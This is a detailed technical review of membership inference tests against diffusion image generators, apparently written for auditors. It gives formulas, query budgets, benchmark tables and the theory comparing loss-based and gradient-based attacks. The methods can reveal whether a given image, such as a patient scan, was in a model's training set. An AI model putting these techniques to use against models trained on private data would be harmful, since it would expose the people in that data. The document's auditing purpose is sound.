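At x = 0 the bias term is zero, but the crowding is 0.99, which reveals the false positive. Do and Alabi use the same pair of points without the shrinkage, so the crowding is exactly 1.

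M can't be zero for an image outside the training set, because it is a weighted average of squared distances to training images and is never less than the smallest of them. But in a very dense cluster even the smallest distance may be tiny, so a held-out image can still have a low M.

The measure also fails when there is too much noise. At ᾱ = 0.1, the weights in the example are nearly even everywhere, and M is 0.18 at the training point x = 1 but 0.10 at x = 0, so the non-member looks more like a member than the training point does. In simulations with the exact formula, Do and Alabi likewise found that the error of an isolated member eventually rose with the timestep. At low noise, the split worked as intended. The crowding around a held-out point inside a cluster rose before timestep 50, while for isolated points, whether members or not, it stayed near zero until much later.

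An outsider can't calculate V directly, since it depends on the training images, but can infer it by nudging the input. In the example, moving the input by 0.001 from a training point changes the response by 0.01. The same nudge from the midpoint changes it by about −0.98, because the weight shifts rapidly from one training point to the other. For an image with d pixel values, the slopes of the response, added up over all d directions, come to

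d/σ − V/σ³

The measured total therefore falls as crowding rises. Do and Alabi build on this result with a test called DIME, which combines an estimate of the total with the size of the response. In their experiments, DIME detected more members than SimA, which shows that the slopes carry useful information. It does not necessarily show that crowded non-members were the main problem, because the researchers weighted the two parts using labelled images instead of the formula.

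### Where real networks depart from the ideal

A developer wouldn't want the ideal denoiser, because a generator that uses it can only reproduce its training images (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025, *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*). A useful model has to differ from the ideal denoiser, and membership tests depend on how much of the ideal denoiser's pattern remains.

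Do and Alabi justify the comparison with a theorem that a neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem shows that a network close to the ideal exists, but not that ordinary training will find it. They acknowledge that measuring the gap is an open problem.

The gap depends partly on the amount of training data. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained denoisers on face-image sets of different sizes. Denoisers trained on larger sets generally did worse on their training images and better on unseen ones. The gap also depends on how long the model trains. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that models learn to generate good new images well before they begin to memorise, and that the interval between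 the two grows with the training set. By this mechanism, the clinic with a few hundred scans and a long training run is more exposed than a company that trains briefly on millions of photographs.

Dodson and colleagues compared real networks with the ideal denoiser. They trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on 50,000, and calculated the ideal denoiser for the same 1,000 images. They gave all three denoisers noised copies of unseen images and counted an output as memorised if it was more than three times closer to one training image than to any other. Here σ is the noise added to an image that has not been shrunk.

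| Denoiser | Memorised outputs at very low noise | Highest rate at any noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, 1,000 images | About 100% for σ below 0.3 | About 100% |
| Network, 1,000 images | Almost none | About 26%, for σ between 1.1 and 5.3 |
| Network, 50,000 images | None | None |

When the small-data network generated whole images, 92.2% of its samples counted as memorised. When the researchers replaced it with the large-data network only at medium noise levels, the figure fell to zero. Replacing it only at the highest or lowest levels made almost no difference.

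They trace the difference at low noise to where in the space the model is trained. In high dimensions, random noise has an almost constant length, so the noised copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1, the shell has a radius of about 5.5, and almost every copy's distance from the image is within 0.3 of that. When the noise is low, the shells don't overlap, and they leave almost all of the space uncovered, including the places where noised copies of unseen images lie. Infinitely many functions fit perfectly on the shells, and the training loss doesn't depend on what they do elsewhere.

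SimA queries the network with a clean image, which lies at the centre of the shell, where the network never trained at that timestep. A small response to a clean training image is therefore an extrapolation, even though the ideal formula predicts it. A variant of SimA averages over noised copies of the image, which moves the queries back to where the network trained. Rao and colleagues introduce the variant for a related reason, that a single clean query is numerically unstable.

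### Which timesteps and images the formula describes badly

Rao and colleagues found that the gap between members and held-out images was usually widest slightly after the smallest timesteps, although in theory the smallest should give the clearest signal. At the very first timesteps, the network has almost no training data between the peaks, so its predictions there are erratic, and the response to a held-out image may even shrink. In their illustration, the useful range is from about timestep 10 to 300. Beyond that, the noise hides which training image is nearest, and the response is a weak indicator of membership.

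Do and Alabi note that the ideal response has sharp jumps. In the two-point example, it drops from 9.45 at x = −0.05 to −9.45 at x = 0.05, and the drop gets steeper as σ shrinks. Real networks tend to smooth such jumps. A gentler slope would widen the range of inputs near the midpoint that produce small responses, so false positives there may be more common than the ideal formula implies.

A larger network might follow the jumps more closely. In Do and Alabi's experiments, a model with about 550 million parameters was most exposed at early timesteps, as the formula predicts, while models with about 35 million showed no such pattern. They attribute the difference to size, but the large model also had different training images, a higher resolution and class labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

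The formula also leaves out how difficult an image is. An ideal denoiser gives every isolated training image a response of zero, but a real network makes larger errors on fine detail, so a held-out picture of a plain sky can be mistaken for a member. Joseph and Hoshen measured this effect on CIFAR-10 and found that the loss distributions for members and non-members overlapped by 45% even at the noise level that separated them best.

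Scores for images unlike anything in the training set are even harder to interpret. If someone submits a holiday photograph to a generator of brain scans, the ideal formula predicts a large response because the nearest scan is far away. But the real network wasn't trained on inputs like this, and Rao and colleagues note that their derivation doesn't hold for them. An unexpectedly low score would therefore be poor evidence that the photograph was in the training set.

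## Choosing a membership test that fits the access

Someone who can get noise predictions for inputs of their choice can use several published membership tests, which require from one to more than a hundred queries per image. Fewer tests are available when the model returns only finished images, and these usually require generating several images for each one tested.

### Tests that compare noise predictions

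The loss test is the simplest of these. Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, run it at a single timestep and compute

‖ε − ε̂(√ᾱ_t · x + σ_t · ε, t)‖²

This test takes one query. On models trained on 12,000 images for 500 epochs (passes through the training set), it had an AUC of 55.2% on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% on CelebA. Joseph and Hoshen got 85.39% from the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, with a model trained for about 4,000 epochs. The experiments differ in other ways, but longer training probably explains much of the gap.

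One weakness of the loss test is that the score depends on which noise the tester happens to draw. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, removed the random draw. Their test, SecMI, moves the image between noise levels by a fixed rule: take the noise prediction, work out the clean image it implies, and mix that image with the same predicted noise at the new level. Ten jumps of ten timesteps turn the original image into a noised version x̃ at timestep 100. The tester then jumps to timestep 110, jumps back, and measures how far the result has drifted:

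‖ψ(φ(x̃)) − x̃‖²

Here φ is the jump up and ψ is the jump back. The whole procedure takes 12 queries. Writing out the two jumps shows that the drift is a fixed multiple of the difference between the noise predictions at timesteps 100 and 110. SecMI therefore measures how consistent the model's predictions are from one noise level to the next.

Most of those queries go on reaching timestep 100. Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*, skip the climb. Their test, PIA, submits the clean image at timestep 0, treats the model's answer as the noise, and checks whether the model predicts that same noise at a later timestep:

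‖ε̂(x, 0) − ε̂(√ᾱ_t · x + σ_t · ε̂(x, 0), t)‖₄

The subscript 4 means raising each error to the fourth power, adding the results and taking the fourth root, which gives large errors more weight than squaring does. PIA needs two queries.

A variant called PIAN first rescales ε̂(x, 0) to the size of standard Gaussian noise, which the denoiser was trained on. The paper's formula multiplies it by N√(π/2)/‖ε̂(x, 0)‖₁, where N is the number of values and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. This gives an average absolute value of about 1.25, but the average for standard Gaussian noise is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Anyone who reimplements PIAN should check this constant.

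SimA, the test from Rao and colleagues, needs only one query because it uses the size of the noise prediction itself. Do and Alabi write it as

‖ε̂(x, t)‖_p

and use p = 4 in their experiments. The averaged version takes the mean size of the prediction over 10 or 30 noised copies.

DIME adds the crowding signal from the previous section. The tester starts from the shrunken image g = √ᾱ_t · x and makes q nudged copies, g + γσ_t · z_k. Each z_k is an array of random +1s and −1s, and γ sets the size of the nudge. The test then computes

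B̂ = average of ‖ε̂(g + γσ_t · z_k, t)‖

V̂ = average of z_k · (ε̂(g + γσ_t · z_k, t) − ε̂(g, t)) / (γσ_t)

DIME = cos φ · B̂² + sin φ · V̂

B̂ estimates the size of the response, and V̂ estimates the sum of the slopes, d/σ − V/σ³. V̂ works because multiplying the change in the response by the random signs that caused it keeps each direction's own slope, since every sign squared is 1, while the cross-effects between directions average out to zero. Both estimates use the same q nudged copies, so together they need q + 1 queries.

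Putting V̂ into the formula for the ideal error gives M = σ²(B² + d − σV̂). In theory, the weight of V̂ should therefore be −σ times the weight of B̂². Do and Alabi instead choose φ, along with the timestep and γ, by trying many combinations on labelled images.

### Correcting for difficult images

An image of a plain sky that was not in the training set can have a lower loss than a training image full of leaves. Three corrections address this: comparing the image's loss with the losses of altered copies, comparing its losses at different noise levels, or giving less weight to fine detail.

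Fu and colleagues use altered copies in their test, PFAMI. The idea is that a model that has memorised an image should handle it better than a slightly changed version. Let L(x) be the denoising error averaged over N timesteps. Written in terms of this error, the score is the average over M altered copies x̃_j of

(L(x̃_j) − L(x)) / L(x)

High scores suggest membership. The test takes (M + 1) × N queries for M altered copies and N timesteps, or 20 with the default of one cropped copy and ten timesteps. Its performance depends heavily on the alteration. On a CelebA model, TPR at 1% FPR was 57.4% with rotation and 46.8% with cropping, but only 4.4% with a change in colour saturation.

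PFAMI had an AUC of 96.5% on that model, compared with 74.1% for SecMI. The altered copies may not account for the whole gap, because Fu and colleagues also adjusted PFAMI's scores, but not SecMI's, using a second model trained on separate images from the same collection. The count of 20 queries excludes those to the second model.

Joseph and Hoshen's temporal self-calibration (October 2026) needs no second model. They assume that difficulty multiplies an image's loss by roughly the same factor at nearby noise levels, while memorisation lowers it mostly in one range. They measure noise by λ = log(ᾱ/σ²), write ℓ for the logarithm of the loss, and compute

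ℓ(λ*) − ½ · (ℓ(λ* − 2.5) + ℓ(λ* + 2.5))

Taking logarithms turns the shared factor into a shared constant, which the subtraction removes. For their CIFAR-10 model, λ* is 0.75, which puts the three measurements at about timesteps 57, 190 and 430 on Ho and colleagues' schedule. Five noise draws at each level require 15 queries in total.

Suppose the sky image, which was not in the training data, has losses of 40, 20 and 10 at those timesteps, and the leafy member has losses of 120, 45 and 30. The sky looks more like a member if we compare only the middle losses, because its loss is lower. But its middle loss equals the value predicted from the outer two, √(40 × 10) = 20, so its score is 0. For the leafy image, the predicted value is 60 and the actual loss is 45, so the member has the lower score, log(45/60) or −0.29.

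Across eight models, the test averaged a TPR of nearly 26% at 1% FPR when it used logarithms, but it did worse than the plain loss test when it didn't.

Lian and colleagues first released the frequency-domain correction in 2025. It targets the larger errors that denoisers make on fine detail. When the loss test was applied to fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on MS-COCO, fine detail made up 60.4% of the image content in the members it missed, but 42.4% in the held-out images it wrongly flagged.

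The correction splits the predicted and target images into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform, scales down the high ones, and converts the result back:

F(x) = IFFT(FFT(x) ⊙ β), where β = 0.2 beyond a frequency radius of 5 and β = 1 within it

The tester then measures the distance between the two filtered images. Since the filter is linear, subtracting the images first and then filtering the difference gives the same distance. High frequencies count for only 4% as much in the squared error.

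The filter takes no extra queries and works with the loss test, SecMI and PIA. On a model trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, it raised PIA's TPR at 1% FPR from 14.66% to 32.91%. On the fine-tuned MS-COCO model, it raised the loss test's TPR from 4.80% to 41.99%. When Lian and colleagues halved the amount of fine-tuning, the same test improved only from 1.60% to 5.40%, so the filter can't make up for a weak signal. It also had only a modest effect on the pre-trained Stable Diffusion.

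### Choosing the timestep and threshold

The best timestep for the loss test depends on the noise schedule. Matsumoto and colleagues found that it was 350 on one schedule and 200 on another, but ᾱ was about 0.7 at both. Averaging the loss over all timesteps did worse than using the loss at the best timestep.

Kong and colleagues use a similar noise level for PIA. On their pixel-based models they run it at timestep 200, where ᾱ is about 0.66, compared with 0.68 at λ* = 0.75. SecMI works at lower noise, and Duan and colleagues found it effective at any timestep from 50 to 150. An ᾱ of about 0.7 is therefore a sensible starting point for loss-based tests and PIA on models trained to predict noise. The best level also depends on the training loss. In flow-matching models, Joseph and Hoshen found that the best level was less noisy when the loss measured errors in the velocity instead of the clean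 image, and less noisy still when it measured errors in the noise. Whether the network itself predicted the velocity, the clean image or the noise made little difference.

A poorly chosen timestep can make a good test look useless. Kong and colleagues used timestep 500 for PIA on Stable Diffusion. Joseph and Hoshen found that, with this setting, PIA identified only 2.76% of members at 1% FPR on a version fine-tuned on MS-COCO when the tester had no captions. Tuning the timestep on other models gave values between 250 and 300 and raised the detection rate to 17.36%.

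The threshold can also come from another model. Kong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in half at random four times and trained a model on each split. They set PIA's threshold on one model to give a 1% FPR, then applied it to the other three. On those three, the average FPR was 1.1% and the TPR was 16.8%, almost the same as on the first model. This is close to the best case, since all four models used the same training recipe and the same pool of images. The threshold will probably transfer less well for an outsider who has to guess the recipe or the image pool.

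A tester can use labelled images from the target model to train a classifier as well as to set a threshold. Duan and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise members from SecMI's pixel-by-pixel errors. On CIFAR-10 this raised TPR at 1% FPR from 9.11% to 37.98%, with no extra queries per image. But the network learned from 20% of the members and held-out images, or 5,000 of each, which is far more than an outsider is likely to have. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by training PFAMI's optional network on 2,000 examples from a shadow model, which the tester trains to imitate the target. That version needs 110 queries per image.

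### Results under one protocol

Do and Alabi ran most of these tests on the same models. For every test, they chose the settings on one half of the labelled images and measured performance on the other half.

| Test | Queries | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 TPR at 1% FPR | CelebA AUC | CelebA TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 84.38% | 6.59% | 73.50% | 5.67% |
| SimA | 1 | 90.43% | 14.07% | 78.21% | 8.91% |
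| PIA | 2 | 88.58% | 14.20% | 80.06% | 9.75% |
| DIME | 2 | 91.50% | 30.88% | 81.02% | 11.63% |
| SimA, averaged | 10 | 91.34% | 16.95% | 82.05% | 9.91% |
| DIME | 11 | 93.35% | 47.23% | 84.55% | 14.08% |
| SecMI | about 12 | 88.51% | 10.45% | 78.03% | 8.64% |
| SimA, averaged | 30 | 92.00% | 16.14% | 82.96% | 12.91% |
| DIME | 31 | 93.89% | 50.77% | 86.31% | 18.78% |

On CIFAR-10, two-query DIME finds more than twice as many members as one-query SimA at the same false-positive rate. The 31-query version of DIME finds half of all members. Averaging SimA over 30 copies barely helps, so the number of queries alone doesn't explain DIME's advantage.

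The gains on CelebA are much smaller. DIME with two queries does worse there than SimA with 30, and even DIME with 31 queries misses four in five members. About two-thirds of DIME's gain in TPR on CelebA came between 11 and 31 queries, whereas on CIFAR-10 most of its improvement came within the first 11. On the larger ImageNet model, going from 2 to 31 queries raised DIME's TPR only from 14.27% to 15.27%.

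The comparison leaves out PIAN, which matters to anyone limited to two queries. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, PIAN had a TPR at 1% FPR of 31.2% on CIFAR-10 and 22.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more categories. Two-query DIME had 30.88% and 22.79%. DIME had the higher AUC on both, but PIAN may be just as good at a low false-positive rate and has fewer settings to tune. On Stable Diffusion, PIAN does much worse than PIA, with a TPR of 4.8% compared with 18.1%. Do and Alabi tested DIME only on pixel-based models, so its performance on latent diffusion models is unknown.

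The table omits temporal self-calibration because its reported results come from a different model. Joseph and Hoshen report a TPR of 62.31% on CIFAR-10 with 15 queries, but they trained their own model. PIA had a TPR of 25.80% on that model, compared with 14.20% in Do and Alabi's experiments, so either members were easier to detect or the tuning was better. Self-calibration did beat PIA, PIAN and SecMI on Joseph and Hoshen's model, but nobody has yet published a direct comparison with DIME.

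Comparisons between papers can be off by much more. On models trained on STL10-U, a collection of unlabelled photographs, the plain loss test had a TPR of 52.14% in Do and Alabi's paper and 2.51% in Joseph and Hoshen's. Do and Alabi trained on 10,000 images and Joseph and Hoshen on 50,000, with different training recipes. The target model made far more difference here than the choice of test usually does.

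Self-calibration has a clearer advantage on latent diffusion models. Joseph and Hoshen tested versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on three image collections, without giving the tests any captions. On MS-COCO, self-calibration had a TPR of 29.16%, compared with 17.36% for PIA with a tuned timestep. It led by a similar margin on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. But on a few hundred pictures of Pokémon, PIA scored higher, 61.30% to 55.77%. Joseph and Hoshen suggest that these pictures are so alike that they differ little in difficulty, which leaves self-calibration little to correct.

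### What the queries cost

Suppose an auditor wants to check 10,000 images.

| Test | Work per image | Denoiser passes in total |
|---|---|---|
| DIME or PIA, 2 queries | 2 passes | 20,000 |
| DIME, 31 queries | 31 passes | 310,000 |
| Ten generated images | 10 × 50 steps = 500 passes | 5,000,000 |

Generating ten images for each candidate takes 250 times as much computation as a two-query test. Text-to-image models often run the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, which would double the total from 5 million passes to 10 million. An image-to-image service with a low strength setting runs only some of the steps. At a strength of 0.2, it would run about a fifth of them, or 1 million passes at one pass per step.

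If 100 of the 10,000 images are members, two-query DIME at 1% FPR would find about 31 of them at the CIFAR-10 rates above, and the 31-query version about 51. At the CelebA rates, they would find 12 and 19. The 31-query version therefore uses 290,000 more passes to find 20 more members at the CIFAR-10 rates and 7 more at the CelebA rates. This may well be worthwhile for an auditor with their own hardware, since a pass through a small denoiser takes little compute.

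An outsider using a public service would have to make 100,000 image requests for the third row. At Stability AI's limit of 150 requests every ten seconds, these would take just under two hours. The price is more likely to be an obstacle than the rate limit.

### When only finished images come back

The oldest black-box tests generate thousands of images and check whether any lie unusually close to the candidate. They barely work on diffusion models. Duan and colleagues tried several of them on a CIFAR-10 model, and the best had an attack success rate of 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 10,000 generated images, Fu and colleagues measured AUCs between 50.2% and 51.7% on CelebA. Matsumoto and colleagues got 50.3% with 12,000 images.

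To find out why, Duan and colleagues also compared 25,000 generated images with the members and with the held-out images, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The distance was 9.66 to the members and 9.85 to the held-out images, so the model's output as a whole was hardly closer to its training data than to unseen images. Newer tests therefore steer the generator towards the candidate.

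ReDiffuse (Li, Dong and colleagues, ICML 2025) tests membership using image-to-image generation. The tester submits the candidate image several times, averages the variations returned, and measures the distance between the average and the original. A smaller distance suggests that the image was in the training data.

Averaging helps because each variation differs from the original for two reasons. One is random and changes with each draw of noise. The other is a consistent error, which should be smaller for images that the model trained on. If the random part has variance V and the consistent error is b, the expected squared distance after averaging n independent variations is

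‖b‖² + V/n

Averaging ten variations removes 90% of the random part of the error but none of the consistent part. The tester must use a different seed each time, or the service will return the same picture and averaging won't reduce the error.

ReDiffuse works without noise predictions, but it needs a service that accepts the caller's image and changes it only slightly. The strength setting for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on AWS allows this in principle. A service that uses the upload only as a loose guide would alter it too much. With a latent diffusion model, the autoencoder also adds error that averaging can't remove and that depends mostly on how detailed the image is.

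*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (Pang and Wang, NDSS security conference, 2025) describes a test that needs only a text prompt. The tester prompts the model with the candidate image's caption, or with one written by a captioning model if the tester has none. The test then compares the generated images with the candidate, using features from an image-recognition network rather than comparing pixel by pixel. Pang and Wang report an AUC of 0.95.

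That figure is for fine-tuned models, which often train many times on a small collection. The test also needs auxiliary images, and usually a shadow model, to establish what scores members get. Captions may matter too. When Duan and colleagues ran SecMI on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MS-COCO, the AUC was 87.5% with the true captions, 82.0% with machine-written ones and 72.0% with none. SecMI uses noise predictions, so these results don't apply directly to this test, but they suggest that a machine-written caption recovers much of the AUC lost when the true caption is missing.

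The initial-noise test of January 2026 also targets fine-tuned models. Common noise schedules leave a faint trace of the image even at the last timestep, so a fine-tuned model can learn to connect that trace with the training image. The tester starts the generator from noise that carries a trace of the candidate image and checks whether the output resembles that image. This requires control over the starting noise, but most public services only let users set the seed.

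SD-MIA (May 2026) targets pre-training data, which is what most artists and photographers want to know about. This is a harder problem even with access to noise predictions. On the original Stable Diffusion, SecMI reached an AUC of about 70% and PIA reached 70.5%, but in both experiments the members came from one image collection and the held-out images from another, so the tests may have detected differences between the collections. Lian and colleagues used members and held-out images from matching distributions, and call the performance of existing attacks on pre-trained models "substandard".

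### Matching the test to the access

The tests in the first seven rows of this table require noise predictions for chosen inputs. The query counts are per candidate image and exclude queries used to choose settings.

| Access and knowledge | Budget | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target and the model it was fine-tuned from | 1 query to each | Joseph and Hoshen's comparison of the two losses | Can't identify the original model's training images |
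| Pixel-based model, with labelled images for tuning | 2 queries | DIME or PIAN | No direct comparison between the two |
| Pixel-based model, with labelled images for tuning | 11 to 31 queries | DIME, or self-calibration at 15 | Gains from extra queries vary widely between datasets |
| Fine-tuned latent diffusion model | 2 queries | PIA with the frequency filter | Very sensitive to the timestep |
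| Fine-tuned latent diffusion model | 15 queries | Temporal self-calibration | Lost to PIA on a small, uniform collection |
| A second model trained on similar images | 20 queries to the target | PFAMI | Training the second model may cost more than all the queries |
| No labelled members, but a similar model the tester can train | 2 queries | PIA, with the timestep and threshold from the similar model | Depends on how closely the two models match |
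| Image-to-image generation at low strength | About 10 images | ReDiffuse | Fails if the service changes the image too much |
| Prompts only, fine-tuned model | Several images | Pang and Wang's test | Needs a good caption and auxiliary images |
| Control of the starting noise, fine-tuned model | At least 1 image | The initial-noise test | Most public services offer only a seed |
| Finished images only, pre-trained model | Depends on the service | SD-MIA | Pre-training data is hard to detect even with noise predictions |

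## What is gained and lost by ignoring architecture and weights

Most of the tests in the previous section treat the denoiser as a function that takes an image and a timestep and returns a noise prediction. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so an auditor can write a test once and run it on every diffusion model a company submits, including later versions with a different network. The company can keep its weights private, and the auditor doesn't have to compute gradients or train shadow models. If two hospitals train generators on similar scans, the auditor can run the same test on both and compare the results.

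Rao and colleagues describe SimA as "agnostic to the exact architecture and weights". Do and Alabi go further and write that DIME and the theory behind it "apply universally across diffusion architecture".

Calling a test "architecture-agnostic" can mean that it runs without the weights, that the tester doesn't need to know how the network is built, or that it works equally well on every design. A test can meet one of these conditions and fail another. SimA needs neither the weights nor a list of the layers, but on one latent diffusion model it did little better than guessing. The tester also still has to know some of the design, namely the noise schedule, whether the network predicts noise or velocity, and whether it expects pixels or latents.

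### When the loss is all a tester needs

Ignoring the weights would cost nothing if they held no extra information about membership. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that this is so under certain assumptions, the main one being about the randomness of training. If a developer trains repeatedly on the same n examples, the weights θ come out differently each time. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of ending up with any particular θ is proportional to

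exp(−(ℓ(θ, x_1) + … + ℓ(θ, x_n)) / T)

Here ℓ(θ, x_i) is the loss on example x_i, and the temperature T sets how random training is. At a low temperature, training almost always ends at weights with a very low total loss.

Now compare the probability of the observed weights if image x was in the training set with their probability if it was not. The losses on the other images contribute the same factor to both, so they cancel. The logarithm of the ratio is

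(τ(x) − ℓ(θ, x)) / T

where τ(x) is roughly the loss that x would typically have under models that never trained on it. (More exactly, it is −T · log E[exp(−ℓ(θ′, x)/T)], averaged over such models θ′.) The weights of the target model enter this formula only through its loss on x.

If the sky image from the previous section has a loss of 20 and models that never saw it also give it 20, the ratio provides no evidence either way. If the leafy image has a loss of 45 where other models would give it 60, the evidence favours membership, even though its loss is more than twice that of the sky image.

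The theorem therefore requires estimating a separate threshold for each image. The corrections for difficult images can be read as attempts to do this with little computation. PFAMI uses altered copies of the image, and temporal self-calibration uses the image's losses at other noise levels. In their own experiments, Sablayrolles and colleagues found that individual thresholds mattered little. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, one threshold for all images gave an accuracy of 77.1%, and individual thresholds estimated from 30 shadow models gave 77.6%.

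The theorem's "black-box" attacker sees the loss. Computing a diffusion model's loss takes noise predictions, which is grey-box access as defined here, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who receives only finished images. It also concerns the full training loss, averaged over timesteps and noise. SimA and DIME use other quantities and beat the plain loss test, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because that test uses one draw of noise, one timestep and the same threshold for every example.

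### The dispute over ordinary training

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the assumption about randomness fails for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard way to train neural networks. SGD repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss on them. The formula above fits a version of SGD in which the steps shrink towards zero and the developer adds carefully chosen noise. Ordinary SGD keeps taking steps of a noticeable size, so the weights jitter around a minimum of the loss. How much they jitter in each direction depends on how steeply the loss curves in that direction.

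In their analysis, the best possible score still includes the loss, but adds other terms. The two that matter most are based on

‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, x)‖² and (H⁻¹∇L_0(θ)) · (H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, x))

Here ∇ℓ(θ, x) is the gradient of the loss on x, ∇L_0 is the gradient of the loss on the other training examples, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The left-hand term measures how far training on x would shift the weights. The right-hand term measures whether that shift is in the direction the other examples push the weights. A tester who sees only the loss on x can't compute either term.

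Suri and colleagues turned this score into an attack and compared it with LiRA, a strong loss-based attack that tests each record using many other models, some trained on it and some not. The new attack did clearly better on shopping records, finding 13.69% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 4.70% for LiRA. Its AUC was slightly higher on pictures of clothing (59.4% versus 57.8%), but LiRA's was higher on handwritten digits (56.8% versus 54.2%).

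The new attack needs no other models, whereas LiRA used 127 for each target. But it requires knowledge of every other record in the training set, and it performs much worse without it. To check whether this knowledge explained the advantage, Suri and colleagues gave the same information to a loss-based attack, which reached an AUC of 73.7% against 79.1% for theirs. The check isn't conclusive, because ordinary LiRA scored 76.7% in the same setting without the extra information, so the loss-based attack evidently made poor use of it.

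Their theory assumes, among other things, that removing a single record leaves the curvature and the final loss unchanged. They expect this to hold unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are often the records most at risk.

The experiments used very small classifiers, some with a single hidden layer of six neurons. For a diffusion model with 35 million weights, H would have about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ entries and occupy roughly five petabytes. An approximation that never stores H worked almost as well in these experiments, though it still took a noticeable time per record. The analysis covers plain SGD with momentum, while developers often train diffusion models with other optimisers, such as AdamW, which Rao and colleagues used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion.

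So the theorem can't guarantee that a grey-box test finds everything, and the counterargument doesn't show how much such a test misses on a diffusion model. Simpler uses of gradients have had mixed results. Carlini and colleagues found that using the size of the gradient raised the overall AUC of attacks on classifiers but didn't improve them at low false-positive rates.

### What gradients add on diffusion models

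The best evidence on diffusion models comes from Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*. Their attack, GSA, rests on the chain rule. At a given timestep, the gradient of the denoising loss with respect to the weights is

2 · (ε̂ − ε)ᵀ · ∂ε̂/∂θ

The first factor is the prediction error, which a grey-box tester can also compute. The second describes how the prediction changes with the weights, and it depends on the image. Two images with the same loss can therefore have different gradients.

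One of the models in their experiments has about 114 million weights, so a single image produces about 114 million gradient values, far too many to train a classifier on. GSA reduces them as follows:

1. The tester adds noise to the image at ten evenly spaced timesteps and computes the ten losses.
2. The tester averages the losses and computes the gradient of that average. (This version is called GSA1. GSA2 computes a gradient at each timestep and averages afterwards, which is slower.)
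3. The tester squares and adds up the gradient values within each layer, which leaves one number per layer.
4. A classifier, trained on the same numbers from shadow models with known members, decides whether the image was a member.

To isolate the benefit of gradients, Pang and colleagues trained another classifier on the losses alone, with the same shadow models and number of timesteps. On a CIFAR-10 model trained on 8,000 images, this classifier had an AUC of 90.9% and a TPR of 13.77% at 1% FPR, compared with 99.9% and 99.7% for GSA1. They also trained a version of Imagen, a text-to-image model, on 30,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. On that model, the loss-based classifier identified 7.3% of members, compared with 99.8% for GSA2.

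The gap is large and the comparison is fair, but it doesn't prove that those members could be found only with access to the weights. Pang and colleagues note that the loss-based attack in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which used 16 shadow models, found 5% of members at 1% FPR after 200 epochs of training and 99% after 4,080. With enough memorisation and a good reference for each image, the loss can be almost as revealing as gradients, though gradients seem to reveal members much earlier in training.

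They also work in some cases where the loss fails. When Pang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model on randomly mirrored images, the loss-based classifier's AUC dropped to 53.6%, so an auditor with only that result would have thought the model almost safe. GSA1 still had an AUC of 87.4%.

The attack takes a lot of computation. Extracting the gradients from Imagen took nearly six hours with GSA2 and under two with GSA1, and the tester first has to train shadow models, two for Imagen and six for the smaller models. The shadow models should also resemble the target. On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, attack accuracy was highest when the shadow and target models had trained for about the same time, and it fell when the shadow models trained for longer. Someone who downloads a model's weights may not know how long the developer trained it.

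GSA also isn't portable the way SimA is. Its classifier takes one number per layer, so using the method on a network with different layers means training a new classifier and new shadow models, which is most of the work.

### Moving a test to a larger network

Do and Alabi examined whether query-based tests still work when the model changes. Four of their models were DDPMs, the kind Ho and colleagues introduced, with about 35 million parameters and 32 × 32-pixel images. The fifth was Guided Diffusion, a public model with about 550 million parameters that generates 256 × 256-pixel images and takes a class label such as "goldfish". Each of its inputs has 64 times as many values as a DDPM input.

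The table shows AUCs on the CIFAR-10 DDPM and on Guided Diffusion. The last column comes from Rao and colleagues, who also attacked a public Guided Diffusion model. Both teams took their held-out images from a later collection, which may have made members easier to pick out.

| Test | CIFAR-10 DDPM (Do and Alabi) | Guided Diffusion (Do and Alabi) | Guided Diffusion (Rao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
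| Loss | 84.38% | 80.64% | 60.38% |
| PIA | 88.58% | 69.88% | 66.44% |
| SecMI | 88.51% | 50.59% | 82.55% |
| SimA | 90.43% | 86.35% | 89.77% |
| DIME, 2 queries | 91.50% | 92.50% | – |

DIME and SimA held up well by this measure. But DIME's TPR at 1% FPR fell from 30.88% to 14.27% even as its AUC rose slightly, so whether it "works equally well" on the larger model depends on which metric the auditor cares about. PIA lost almost 19 points of AUC. SecMI's AUC dropped to the level of guessing, although its balanced accuracy at the best threshold was still 66.67%. Its scores still carried some information, but a lower score no longer reliably meant a likelier member.

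The two Guided Diffusion columns differ by 20 points for the loss test and 32 for SecMI. Part of the difference may come from the class label, which Do and Alabi supplied with every query. When Rao and colleagues did the same, SecMI's AUC fell to 73.61%. Do and Alabi also re-implemented the tests and describe SecMI as using randomly drawn noise, whereas the original moves between noise levels by a fixed rule. An auditor comparing two models should run identical code on both, because a gap between published figures may come from differences in the code.

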